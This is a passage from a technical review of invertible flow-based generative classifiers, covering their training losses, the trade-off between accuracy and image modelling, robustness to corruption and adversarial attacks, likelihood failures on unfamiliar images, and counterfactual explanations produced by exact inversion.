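The first part of the loss measures how well the model predicts the image, and the second how well it predicts the label from the image. For a model that ignored the labels and gave ten classes equal probability, the second part would be log 10, or 3.3 bits. The first part, for the CIFAR-10 model, was 3.47 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, or about 10,700 bits in all. The second part would therefore be about 0.03 per cent of the loss, so a slightly better model of textures can lower the loss by more than perfect classification would.

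Izmailov and colleagues note that a perfect model of each class would also classify as well as possible. But real flows are imperfect, and improving their label predictions barely lowers this loss.

Ignoring the labels is also safer, because a confident mistake can add any number of bits to the loss, while equal probabilities never add more than 3.3. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the risk of confident mistakes pushes the classes together. When they replaced the Gaussians with distributions that penalize outlying points less, they saw no significant difference, so this risk is probably not the main reason the classes are close together.

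They also built a data set to test whether detail unrelated to the class is the cause. They put CIFAR-10 photographs behind handwritten digits, which leaves the digits as informative as before but makes the images much harder to model, at 4.58 bits per number instead of 1.10. With an extra classification term in the loss, a flow still recognized 98 per cent of the digits. But as on CIFAR-10, the flow gave blends of two images from different classes densities no lower than those of real images, whereas blends of plain digits were far less likely than real ones. So background detail can fill the gap between classes in the model's density even when the model classifies well.

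A flow can classify accurately even when the label has little effect on the likelihood. For the right class out of ten to get a probability of 99.999 per cent, its natural log-density only has to exceed each of the others by about 14. The log-densities of photographs run into the thousands and vary by much more than 14 between photographs, so an image paired with a wrong label doesn't stand out as unlikely.

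More powerful flows have not removed the problem. *Flowing Backwards* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that TARFlow, trained by likelihood, had 40 per cent accuracy on small ImageNet images. But some other generative classifiers do well. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify an image, the method adds noise to it, has the model remove the noise once for each candidate class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. On Waterbirds, a benchmark with two kinds of bird, this classified 96.8 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 88.8 per cent for standard classifiers. Part of the reason may be that diffusion models train on a reweighted approximation of the likelihood. However, they have no class means to measure distances from, so they lack the flow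 classifier's simple geometry.

The most direct remedy for flows is to give the label more weight. Fetaya and colleagues divided the likelihood loss by the number of dimensions, 3,072, and added −log p(y | x) at full weight. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 56.8 to 83.2 per cent. The negative log-likelihood rose from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per dimension, an increase of about 215 bits per image, while the model gained at most 3.3 bits of information about the label. When they reserved a few features for the class and used the rest for everything else, accuracy reached 84.0 per cent with nearly the same negative log-likelihood.

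### FlowGMM and distant class means

Izmailov and colleagues call their model FlowGMM, for flow Gaussian mixture model. They trained it only to maximize likelihood, yet with labels for all training images it reached 88.44 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. This seems to contradict Fetaya and colleagues' argument.

The position of the class means probably explains this. Izmailov and colleagues draw each mean at random from a standard normal distribution with as many dimensions as the image, and keep it fixed. In D dimensions, two such means are about √(2D) apart, which is 78 for CIFAR-10 (D = 3,072). A feature vector drawn from one class has an expected squared distance of D to its own mean and 3D to any other. Log-likelihood falls by half the squared distance, so placing an image at the wrong class mean lowers its log-likelihood by about D, which is 3,072 nats or 4,400 bits. The limit of 3.3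 bits applies only if the model can ignore the labels without harming its fit to the images, which it can't do when the means are this far apart.

Ardizzone and colleagues also tried fixing the class means on a sphere, but accuracy rose only from 38 to 60 per cent, so fixing the means is not enough on its own. The distance between the means probably matters, and the network and training may matter too.

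FlowGMM is designed mainly to learn from data in which only a small part is labelled. The loss uses the Gaussian of the image's class if the image is labelled, and the whole mixture if it is not. Training can therefore map an unlabelled image near any class mean. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled images, the model reached 73.13 per cent accuracy without unlabelled data and 78.24 per cent with 46,000 unlabelled images added.

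Adding another term to the training objective raised this to 80.9 per cent. With this term, the model labels one of two randomly shifted or flipped versions of an image, and training raises the likelihood of the other version under that label. The method did better on text. With 200 labelled news articles, represented by features from the language model BERT, it assigned 84.8 per cent of articles to the correct one of four topics, compared with 80.6 per cent for the best competing method.

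The unlabelled images help by pulling the boundary away from the data. When the class means are far apart, few feature vectors should lie midway between them. With means 6 apart, for example, the mixture is about 45 times less dense at the midpoint than at either mean. With means only 2 apart, as in the worked example, it is densest at the midpoint. On handwritten digits, a model trained on 1,000 labelled images alone placed 1,089 of the unlabelled images within a distance of 5 from the boundary. Adding the unlabelled images and the extra term to training reduced that number to 143.

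Because the means are so far apart, nearly every class probability is close to 0 or 1, even when the model is wrong. Izmailov and colleagues correct this after training by giving all the Gaussians one shared variance, σ², chosen on held-out images. Dividing the squared distances by σ² makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which mean is nearest. In the worked example, a variance of 4 would reduce A's probability from 0.73 to 0.56. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.8 to 3.8 percentage points.

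### Hybrid models

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, do without class means. They keep the flow's single Gaussian and add an ordinary linear head. One pass through the network gives both the class probabilities and the density of the image, and training maximizes

log p(y | x) + λ log p(x)

The weight λ is small, to make up for the fact that an image has thousands of dimensions and a label has one. On photographs of house numbers, with D again the number of dimensions, Nalisnick and colleagues found:

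| λ | Classification error | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.26% | 15.40 |
| 0.1/D | 4.86% | 3.35 |
| 1/D | 5.23% | 2.40 |
| 10/D | 7.27% | 2.23 |

Even the smallest weight on the images made the density model far better but lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. On handwritten digits, the error rose from 0.67 per cent with no weight on the images to 4.01 per cent with a weight of 10/D.

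A hybrid model and a Gaussian mixture both classify with a linear rule, but they arrange the classes differently. In the hybrid model, the features of all classes together should form one bell-shaped cloud, which the head divides with flat boundaries. Training does not require a gap between the classes, and a boundary may pass through the densest part of the cloud. The hybrid model also estimates the image's density regardless of class. Mackowiak and colleagues therefore distinguish hybrid models from true generative classifiers, whose feature space has an explicit class structure.

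### The information-bottleneck loss

Ardizzone and colleagues keep the Gaussian mixture but train it with a loss from information theory. The information bottleneck is a principle for learning features Z that retain what an input X reveals about its label Y and as little else as possible. It minimizes

I(X, Z) − β I(Y, Z)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Beta sets how much the label counts.

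An invertible network's features determine its input exactly, so for continuous inputs I(X, Z) is infinite whatever the network has learned, and a bottleneck cannot minimize it. Ardizzone and colleagues avoid this by adding random noise to each pixel value before the image enters the network. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of the step between adjacent intensity levels. The network is still invertible, but its inverse returns the noisy image, so the features no longer determine the original exactly and carry only finite information about it.

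The noise alone determines how much information is lost, so despite the name, the network does not learn to remove information from its features. An invertible map can't change mutual information. For example, a network that doubled every value would double both the noise and the gaps between pixel values, leaving the original as easy to recover as before. Training instead lowers an estimate of I(X, Z) that relies on the network's own density model. The proof by Ardizzone and colleagues implies that this estimate is too high by exactly the amount by which the density model misfits the images, so lowering it amounts to fitting the images better.

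In practice the loss has two terms:

L_X = −log p(x) = −log Σ p(k) p(z | k) − log |det J|

L_Y = −log p(y | x)

loss = L_X + β L_Y

L_X is the ordinary loss of a normalizing flow, with the whole mixture in place of a single Gaussian. It is low when the image is likely under the mixture, whichever class that is. L_Y is low when the correct class has a high probability, however unlikely the image may be. Each term needs its minus sign because a better fit raises the log-probability, whereas training lowers the loss. (Ardizzone and colleagues define the second term without the minus sign and subtract it, which gives the same loss.)

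When β is 0, the labels don't affect training and the model is a plain flow. When β is very large, only the classification term matters and the model is trained like an ordinary classifier. When β is 1, the two terms add up to −log p(x, y), the loss used in the likelihood training that fails.

At β = 1, the loss does not push an image away from the wrong class mean, as the worked example shows. Suppose the image belongs to class A, and training could move its first feature from 0.5 to 1.5. Both positions are 0.5 away from A's mean, but the second is farther from B's. L_Y falls from 0.31 to 0.05 because the correct class becomes more probable. L_X, leaving out the volume correction, rises from 4.34 to 4.61 because the point is now farther from the mixture as a whole. The total at β = 1 is 4.66 in both positions, while at β = 10 it falls from 7.48 to 5.09.

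Without that push, the class means tend to collapse together during likelihood training, according to Ardizzone and colleagues. If the push is too strong, the means keep drifting apart and training becomes unstable, so the researchers soften the labels slightly, setting the target probability for the correct class a little below 1.

Because L_X grows with the number of dimensions, β has to be large to have much effect. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore report γ, which is β divided by the number of dimensions. At γ = 1, where β is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.73 per cent, compared with 93.49 per cent for an ordinary ResNet trained in the same way. Setting γ = 1 balances image and label exactly as a hybrid model with λ = 1/D does, and almost exactly as Fetaya and colleagues' reweighted loss does. The three groups reached nearly the same solution from different starting points, and their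 results differ mainly because of the networks, the data and the form of the head.

Mackowiak and colleagues train their ImageNet classifiers with the bottleneck loss, using values of β from 1 to 32, and train one version on the class term alone. They leave a constant factor out of β to keep the numbers manageable, so their β = 1 gives the label far more weight than plain likelihood training does.

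## What does invertibility cost in accuracy, and does it add robustness?

To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses by being invertible, Mackowiak and colleagues built an invertible network as similar to ResNet-50 as they could and trained it on ImageNet in 2020. They replaced the residual blocks with coupling blocks and the pooling with invertible transforms. Their seven versions differ only in β, the weight that the information-bottleneck loss puts on separating the classes.

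### Accuracy against image modelling

| Model | Accuracy | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 |
| β = 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 |
| β = 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 |
| β = 16 | 75.5% | 17.43 |
| β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 |
| class term only | 76.3% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | none |

The last column measures how well a model predicts photographs, and lower is better. A plain flow, with β = 0, reached 2.59.

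The ResNet-50 and the version with only the class term have essentially the same training loss. Making the model invertible, including the switch to classifying by distance from class means, therefore lowers accuracy by roughly the 1.1 points between them. Modelling the images as well lowers it by up to nine more points.

The invertible network also takes about twice the computation, with 9.1 billion multiply-and-add operations per image compared with 4.1 billion, and has 77.5 million parameters compared with 25.6 million. About 22 million of its parameters describe the class means. Each mean has 150,528 coordinates, so 1,000 independent means would have needed about 150 million parameters. Mackowiak and colleagues instead built most of the coordinates from 128 shared vectors.

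For explanation, the trade-off between the two columns matters more than the lost point of accuracy. A pixel value has 256 levels, so a model that assigned them all equal probability would need 8 bits per number. At β = 4 and above, the models need more than 8 bits. Their inverses may still work, but their densities are a poor guide to which feature vectors correspond to ordinary photographs, and a counterfactual has to be chosen from that feature space. At β = 1 the density is much better, but the classifier misclassifies a third of its test images.

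The balance between the two objectives also affects how much of the image influences each feature. Mackowiak and colleagues measured how far away a pixel can be and still noticeably affect a feature near the end of the network. For β up to 4, the region of strong influence was only about 64 pixels wide, which is what repeatedly halving the image would produce without further mixing between neighbours. At higher β, the region's width was closer to the ResNet's. They suggest that local detail matters more than long-range structure for predicting images.

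Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, later tested the β = 1 model on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and measured only 51.1 per cent accuracy, against 91.9 per cent for a ResNet-50. Choosing among fewer classes should be easier, so the score should have been above the original 67.3 per cent. Mackowiak and colleagues averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, but that usually adds only a few points. The images may have been prepared differently, but Chen, Inouye and Gao don't discuss the discrepancy. Until this is resolved, the 2020 accuracy at β = 1 is less certain than it appears in the table.

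### TARFlow as a classifier

More recent flows generate far better images, and *Flowing Backwards* (Chen, Xu and colleagues) tests whether they also classify better. It starts from TARFlow, which cuts an image into patches and transforms each patch using the patches before it. To generate images of a chosen class, TARFlow also takes as input a class embedding, a list of numbers learned for that class. Classifying an image exactly would therefore take one run for each of the 1,000 classes.

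Their method replaces the 1,000 runs with one forward and one backward pass. It first gives every class the same weight and feeds TARFlow the average of all the class embeddings. It then computes the log-likelihood of the image and uses backpropagation to find which class's weight would raise that likelihood fastest if it were increased slightly. That class is the prediction. Working out the derivative gives

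score of class k = (eₖ − ē) · g / K

where eₖ is the embedding of class k, ē is the average embedding, K is the number of classes, and g is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the embedding, taken at ē. A class scores highly if its embedding lies far from the average in the direction that makes the image more likely.

This straight-line approximation can pick a different class from the exact comparison. Suppose three classes have embeddings that are single numbers, 0, 3 and 6, and the image is most likely at an embedding of 4. The likelihood is still rising at the average, 3, so the method picks the class at 6. If the peak is symmetric, the exact comparison would pick the class at 3, which is closer to 4. In practice, Chen, Xu and colleagues found that taking more gradient steps hardly changed the predictions. The accuracy also roughly matched the best of their linear probes,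 simple classifiers trained on the features of a single layer.

This is how they measured TARFlow's 40 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, using photographs of 64 by 64 pixels. To improve it, Chen, Xu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards TARFlow's intermediate features for resembling those of DINOv2, a vision model trained beforehand on a large collection of unlabelled images. They call this alignment. TARFlow has eight blocks, and the result depends on which of them they align:

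| Model | Training steps | Accuracy | Image error (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARFlow | 400,000 | 37.4% | 12.91 |
| TARFlow | 1,000,000 | 40.0% | 11.76 |
| aligned in the last two blocks | 400,000 | 57.8% | 11.71 |
| aligned in the last two blocks | 1,000,000 | 57.0% | 11.25 |
| aligned in the first two blocks | 400,000 | 61.6% | 12.73 |

FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. Aligning the two blocks that process the photograph first gives the best classifier but worse images than aligning the last two.

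The extra accuracy depends heavily on using DINOv2. When Chen, Xu and colleagues aligned TARFlow with the pretrained models CLIP and MAE instead, the images improved but accuracy stayed close to where it started, at 39.0 per cent with CLIP and 37.6 per cent with MAE. So the flow's information about classes seems to have come from DINOv2, not from modelling images more accurately.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2020. The images here have about a twelfth as many pixels. Mackowiak and colleagues trained their models to separate classes, whereas TARFlow is an image generator that Chen, Xu and colleagues use as a classifier after training. The aligned versions also benefit from DINOv2's training data. TARFlow has no class means to measure distances from, so higher accuracy alone would not produce a better version of the 2020 explanations.

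Better image generation can even reduce accuracy. Chen, Xu and colleagues also trained a TARFlow on compressed versions of larger images. Between 400,000 and 1,000,000 training steps, its FID improved from 13.82 to 13.05 while its accuracy fell from 46.0 to 40.2 per cent. Chen, Inouye and Gao found the same pattern in autoregressive generative classifiers, whose accuracy fell from 83.3 to 65.0 per cent as the models grew and their images improved.

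### Flows in 2026

Recent work on flows has mostly focused on image quality. In *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) train TARFlow on images with varying amounts of added noise. With little noise, the model generates rich local texture but poor overall structure. More noise improves the structure but blurs the details. They therefore generate a noisy image first and then denoise it in several steps.

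*SRC-Flow* (2026) reports an FID of 1.65 on ImageNet at 256 pixels, compared with 3.32 for that model and 4.69 for TARFlow. It applies the flow to a compact set of features from a pretrained vision model instead of to pixels. *MIMFlow* (2026) also puts an autoencoder in front of its flow, and it tests the learned features with a linear probe. As in the galaxy classifier, the flow's exact inverse recovers only the encoder's output, and a separate decoder has to produce the image.

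In *Beyond the Loss Curve*, Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate TARFlow for each ImageNet class at 64 pixels and calculated that the best possible classifier would mislabel only 4.0 per cent of the images these flows generated. The flows' likelihoods are correct by definition for those images, so comparing them gives the best possible answer. For real photographs the likelihoods are only estimates, and the ordinary TARFlow's 40 per cent accuracy is a better indication of how far they can be trusted.

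### Corruption and confidence

Researchers have often expected generative classifiers to be more robust and easier to explain. Mackowiak and colleagues tested their robustness by damaging the ImageNet test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. They also measured how much an attacker has to change an image to fool each model.

| Model | Corruption error | Detection of corrupted images | Size of successful attack |
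|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 98.5 | 75.6 | 0.016 |
| β = 2 | 92.5 | 73.6 | 0.014 |
| β = 8 | 86.8 | 65.9 | 0.009 |
| β = 32 | 83.1 | 55.8 | 0.008 |
| class term only | 83.4 | 44.2 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.2 | none | 0.008 |

Corruption error is a standard score, scaled so that AlexNet, a network from 2012, gets 100; lower is better. No flow classifier matched the ResNet, and the models that described images best did worst. This is partly because the flows also make more mistakes on clean images. But the ResNet also did better on a second score that counts only the additional errors caused by corruption, with 109 against 113 to 119 for the flows.

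The flow classifiers became less certain on damaged images than the ResNet did, which is useful if someone acts on the uncertainty. They were also less overconfident on clean images. Among predictions made with at least 99.7 per cent confidence, no more than 0.3 per cent should be wrong. The actual share was about 2.0 per cent for the ResNet, 1.5 per cent for the version with only the class term, and 1.2 per cent at β = 1. Mackowiak and colleagues suspect that the arrangement of class means accounts for part of the improvement, because the version with only the class term has nearly the same loss as the ResNet. Another common calibration measure, averaged over all classes and confidence levels, showed almost no difference.

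Chen, Inouye and Gao also compared the β = 1 flow with a ResNet-50 on five other test sets, including sketches and objects in unusual positions. The flow was far less accurate on four of them. On sketches, it scored 14.6 per cent and the ResNet-50 scored 45.5 per cent. On the fifth set, photographs selected because ordinary networks misclassify them, both scored below 4 per cent. These results come from the same test that gave the unexplained 51.1 per cent, so they may understate the flow's robustness.

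### Adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Mackowiak and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack on 200 images with pixel values between 0 and 1. This attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model choose a particular wrong class.

At β = 1, the attack had to change the image about twice as much as it did for the ResNet (0.016 versus 0.008). This advantage shrank as β grew and was gone by β = 16. Even the larger change was hard to see, and the attack succeeded on every image. A model therefore can't have both this modest protection and accuracy close to a ResNet's.

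When an attack on the β = 1 or β = 2 model succeeded, the model was practically 100 per cent confident in the wrong class, even though the attack required that class to win only narrowly. The ResNet's average confidence was 67 per cent. Mackowiak and colleagues traced this to the later part of the search, when the attack shrinks the change and the image happens to move into a region of even greater confidence. They consider the generative classifiers more vulnerable by this measure.

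A flow classifier might also resist attacks by flagging images whose likelihood is unusual. The detection score is the percentage chance that the detector ranks an altered image as more unusual than a normal one, so guessing scores 50. At β = 1, the detector scored 91.7 on attacked images. When the attack was also designed to fool the detector, the score fell to 75.3, and the change needed to the image nearly doubled again, to 0.031. At β = 2, the score fell from 77.3 to 36.8, which is worse than guessing.

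The altered images had lower contrast. Adversarial noise lowers an image's likelihood under the model and low contrast raises it, so the two effects can cancel and the likelihood can look normal.

### Why unfamiliar images can be highly likely

Detection of ordinary damage was just as uneven. At β = 1 the detector scored 95 or more on noise, fog and reduced contrast, but 43.5 on changes in brightness and 33.0 on snow. The snow score means that the detector usually rated a snowy photograph as more normal than a clean one. (The table's average of 75.6 is calculated from the 15 separate scores; the paper prints 67.9, which doesn't match them.)

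Nalisnick et al. (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, had already found that likelihood can fail completely as a test of whether an input resembles the training data. Flows trained on images of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing, and flows trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to ImageNet images. For constant-volume flows, they could explain the difference by the mean and variance of the pixel values in the two data sets and the curvature of the model's density.

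In a Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions and unit variance, a random draw typically has a squared distance of about 3,072 from the mean. The log-density is about 1,536 nats higher at the mean than at a typical draw, yet practically no draw lands near the mean. Images that vary less than the training images can likewise lie closer to the dense centre and receive high likelihoods without resembling any training image. For this reason, Mackowiak and colleagues flagged images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. That would explain how their detector catches low-contrast images, but the detector can't catch an unfamiliar image whose likelihood falls in the normal range.

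Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for the cause inside the coupling layers. In an affine layer, large scale factors raise the log-likelihood through the volume correction, while large outputs lower it through the Gaussian term. The layer can use large scale factors and keep its outputs small by predicting each pixel in one half of the image from the unchanged half, subtracting the prediction with its shift, and magnifying the small remainder. If the prediction is within 0.1 of the true value, the layer can multiply the remainder by 10 and keep the output no larger than 1, which adds log 10, or 2.3, to the log-likelihood. If the prediction is within 0.01, it can multiply by 100 and add 4.6.

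Nearby pixels have similar colours in almost any image, so a layer can predict a pixel from its neighbours whatever the picture shows. A layer trained on clothing predicts the pixels of a handwritten digit just as well. Large areas of a single colour are easiest to predict and get the largest scale factors, which fits the finding that simple images tend to receive high likelihoods.

Kirichenko and colleagues then made it much harder to predict pixels from their neighbours by having each layer change the whole top or bottom half of the image. The later layers still predicted the missing half of a digit almost perfectly, even though the flow had been trained only on images of clothing, because the preceding layer had already encoded information about the missing half in the visible half. Together, the layers therefore pass along the pixels of any image, whether or not it resembles the training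 data.

Flows can tell the data sets apart, but ordinary likelihood training doesn't make them do so. When Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained a flow to give one data set high likelihood and another low likelihood, it did. Detection improved when they limited how much information could pass through the small networks inside the coupling layers, and when they trained the flow on features from a pretrained network instead of on pixels. But a flow trained on such features no longer inverts all the way to the image. Other researchers have proposed corrected scores that keep the flow on pixels, but *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) found that these still fail in specific cases.

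Because of the same weakness, a high likelihood under the flow is not enough to show that a counterfactual image is realistic. A smooth, low-contrast image can have a higher likelihood than a real photograph, so judging realism still requires looking at the edited image or comparing it with real examples of the class.

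## How does exact inversion turn a decision into a changed image?

To make a counterfactual image, we first find a feature vector that gets a different score, which takes only a little algebra because the head is linear. The inverse then turns that vector into an image. Three research groups have published versions of this method, which differ mainly in the direction they move the features.

### The counterfactual formula

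Let g be the invertible feature map, so that z = g(x), and suppose the classifier has two classes and a single logit, w · z + b. Adding a multiple a of the weight vector w to the features gives a new logit:

w · (z + a·w) + b = (w · z + b) + a·|w|²

Here |w|² is the squared length of w, which is the sum of its squared weights. The logit changes by exactly a·|w|², whatever the image. Sixt and colleagues define the counterfactual as the inverse of the new features:

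x′ = g⁻¹(z + a·w)

This lets us choose the score in advance. To move the logit from L to a target T, we set a = (T − L)/|w|². If |w|² is 4 and an image has logit 6, a = −1.5 moves it to the decision boundary, where the logit is 0. With a = −3, the new image has logit −6, so the classifier is as confident in the other class as it was in the original one.

Moving along w is the shortest way in feature space to reach any chosen logit. A step d changes the logit by w · d, which equals the length of w times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. A step at 60 degrees to w therefore has to be twice as long as a step along w to have the same effect.

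A more common way to find out what would change a logit is to compute its gradient, which gives the logit's rate of change with respect to each pixel. These rates describe very small changes to the image, and predictions based on them become unreliable as the changes grow. The counterfactual formula is exact for steps of any size because the inverse accounts for the network's nonlinearity.

### A worked example

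Consider a network with two inputs and two features,

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂ + x₁²

and let the logit be z₂ − 1. The weight vector is then (0, 1), the constant is −1, and |w|² is 1. The input (1, 2) has the features (1, 3) and the logit 2. Reaching the boundary takes a = −2, which changes the features to (1, 1). To invert them, we read off x₁ = 1 and subtract its square from z₂, which leaves x₂ = 0. The counterfactual is (1, 0), and its logit is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, as intended.

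In input space, the boundary is the parabola x₂ = 1 − x₁². The counterfactual lies on this parabola at a distance of 2 from the original point (1, 2), but another point on it is closer. Minimizing the distance gives 2x₁³ + 3x₁ − 1 = 0, whose only real solution is about 0.31. The nearest boundary point is about (0.31, 0.90), at a distance of 1.3.

In feature space the order is reversed. The point (0.31, 0.90) has the features (0.31, 1), which are 2.1 away from the original features, while the counterfactual's features are 2 away. The formula finds the smallest change in feature space, which may not be the smallest change in the image. This change also depends on the coordinates the network happened to learn.

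These two boundary points also suggest different explanations. The counterfactual changes only x₂, which suggests that x₁ doesn't matter, whereas the nearest point changes both coordinates. Yet at (1, 2) the logit rises twice as fast with x₁ as with x₂. The formula holds x₁ fixed because z₁ is a copy of x₁ and the head gives z₁ no weight, but x₁ also affects the logit because z₂ includes x₁².

For some inputs, changing only the number that the counterfactual leaves alone could even reverse the decision. The input (1, 0.5) has logit 0.5, and its counterfactual is again (1, 0), with x₁ unchanged. But lowering x₁ alone from 1 to 0 would make the logit −0.5 and change the class. So we can't conclude that a classifier ignores whatever a counterfactual leaves alone.

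### What the algebra guarantees

A counterfactual image gets exactly the chosen score, apart from numerical errors, in every invertible network with a linear head, even an untrained one with random weights. The untrained network's counterfactuals would probably look like the original image with noise added.

The guarantee covers only the score. Whether the image looks realistic and preserves everything irrelevant to the class depends on what the network has learned, so researchers have to check the results. Sixt and colleagues train their network partly as a normalizing flow, which makes the training images likely under the model, but edited features may correspond to images unlike any of them. Their claim that the flow objective "ensures that inverting the function results in realistic looking images" therefore seems too strong.

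Even the guarantee about the score is weaker with more than two classes, because the formula controls the difference between two logits and a third can overtake both. Suppose the logits are 5 for class A, 3 for B and 4.5 for C. A step that moves A and B to 4 and leaves C unchanged produces an image that the classifier assigns to C. Running the classifier on the finished image would reveal the change to C.

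### Images that keep the same score

The same algebra gives images that look different but have the same score. In the example above, changing z₁ does not affect the logit. If we set z₁ to 0 or 2 and leave z₂ at 3, the inverse gives the inputs (0, 3) and (2, −1), which both have logit 2, like the original (1, 2). In general, any step in z at a right angle to w leaves the score unchanged.

*Interpretability Through Invertibility* (2020), an earlier paper by Sixt's group, adds these same-score images to the counterfactuals. A counterfactual shows only one way of changing the score, while same-score images show how much an image can change without affecting it. For instance, if faces with very different hair colours all get the same score, hair colour alone doesn't determine the score.

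The classifier may still use hair colour. Between (1, 2) and (0, 3), x₁ falls from 1 to 0, but the logit stays at 2 because x₂ rises from 2 to 3. Lowering x₁ alone would have reduced the logit to 1. Similarly, a face with different hair may keep the same score because a change around the mouth offsets the change in hair.

### Three choices of step

The published methods all edit the features and invert the result, but they take different steps:

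| Version | Direction of the step | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | perpendicular to the boundary between the two likeliest classes | at the boundary |
| Sixt and colleagues | along the weight vector | at any chosen logit |
| Hvilshøj and colleagues | from the average features of one class towards those of another | at the boundary, and at a point beyond it |

With two classes, Zhuang's and Sixt's steps have the same direction. Hvilshøj's direction can be different, which affects how we should interpret the resulting images.

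### Projecting onto the boundary

For classes i and j, the boundary consists of the feature vectors that give both classes the same logit. The vector d = wᵢ − wⱼ is perpendicular to it. If L is the difference between the two logits, the nearest boundary point to z is

z − (L / |d|²)·d

This is the counterfactual formula with d in place of w. Zhuang and colleagues invert this point and define the explanation as the original input minus the inverted point. They pick the two classes with the highest predicted probabilities, which makes a third class less likely to overtake them.

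They first tried the method on points in a plane that form two interleaving half circles, one for each class, so they could draw the whole boundary. When they trained a network on 1 per cent of the data, its boundary followed the half circles only roughly. With all the data, the boundary took on their shape, and the gap between the classes in feature space widened. This isn't yet an advantage of invertibility, because any classifier's boundary in two dimensions can be drawn by testing a grid of points. For images, a grid is impossible, and people can only look at individual boundary points.

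Zhuang and colleagues also use the boundary point to measure how important each input number is. They take the slope of the logit with respect to that number at the boundary point, multiply it by how far the number has moved, and drop the sign. In the parabola example, the formula gives the boundary point (1, 0), where the slopes are 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Since x₁ hasn't moved and x₂ has moved by 2, their importances are 0 and 2. These values depend on which boundary point we choose, and the nearest one in input space would give about 0.43 and 1.10 instead.

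To test this measure, the researchers generated data with ten input numbers, only three of which carried information about the class. The network gave high importance to the correct three, with values comparable to those from a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The test is useful because the researchers knew the right answer, but since the random forest also found it, the test doesn't show that invertibility reveals anything simpler methods miss.

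In their third test, Zhuang and colleagues used a classifier of handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. They interpolated between a digit's features and its boundary point, and inverted the points along the way into images. As an 8 moved towards the boundary with 3, its left half faded. As a 7 moved towards the boundary with 2, a line appeared at the bottom. They conclude that the 8 is not a 3 because of its left half, and that the 7 is not a 2 because it lacks the bottom line.

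These explanations are plausible, and the network does give the two classes equal scores at the end of each series. But anyone who knows digits would have guessed the same explanations. We can check whether such images correctly show which attributes matter to a classifier only if we know those attributes independently.

### What changes along the weight vector

Sixt and colleagues came closest to such a test. They generated pictures of two abstract animals, each built from eight blocks, that differ in the position of one pair of legs. They made the animal's colour and block shape correlate with the class, and chose the background and the animal's position independently of the class.

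Their classifier is a version of Glow with 261 million parameters and 96.7 per cent accuracy. After each of its seven blocks of layers, the network sets aside half of its channels, so the head receives only part of the information in the image. The inverse also needs the channels that were set aside, so Sixt and colleagues store the values of those channels for the original image and put them back unchanged. The step along w therefore affects only the features that reach the head.

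Because a program draws the animals, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and record how the classifier responded. They also trained an ordinary network to read the attributes from a picture. They applied it to series of counterfactuals that covered 99 per cent of the distribution of logits, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest value of each attribute within a series:

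| Attribute | Average change in the counterfactuals | Decisions reversed by changing it alone | Consistency of its effect (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 0.662 | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Block shape | 0.624 | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Colour | 0.440 | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Horizontal position | 0.105 | 3.4% | 0.000 |
| Background | 0.045 | 2.6% | 0.006 |

The last column shows the share of the variation in the logit that a linear fit to the attribute explains. A value near 0 means the attribute raises the logit in some pictures and lowers it in others. The first three attributes run from 0 to 1, background from 0.05 to 0.95, and position over a range of 0.8.

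The three attributes related to the class changed much more than the other two, which Sixt and colleagues take as support for the method. But block shape changed more than colour, even though the classifier relied more on colour by both other measures. Someone who judged importance by the size of the visible change would therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

A likely reason is that block shape correlates with leg position in the training pictures, over most of the range of leg positions. Animals with legs clearly inwards usually have cubic blocks, and those with legs clearly outwards usually have round ones. Colour is informative mainly in the narrow range where the leg position is ambiguous. A network that has learned what realistic animals look like may change the blocks along with the legs, whether or not the blocks matter much to the score. The counterfactual would then partly show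 what usually accompanies a change of class.

The table also shows that the unrelated attributes don't stay completely fixed. Horizontal position shifted by about 13 per cent of its range and background by 5 per cent. Some of this may be measurement error, but people could see slight changes in the background, which misled some participants in the group's user study. It is also unclear whether the classifier ignores these attributes, since changing the position alone reversed 3.4 per cent of decisions, almost as many as changing the block shape. In an individual picture, a small shift in position could therefore be part of what changed the score.

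### Moving between class averages

Hvilshøj and colleagues apply their method, ECINN, to flow classifiers trained with the information-bottleneck loss. To change an image from class p to class q, the shortest route would be along the difference between the two class means. ECINN uses the training images instead. It groups them by the class that the network predicts, averages the features within each group, and takes the difference:

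Δ = average features of class q − average features of class p

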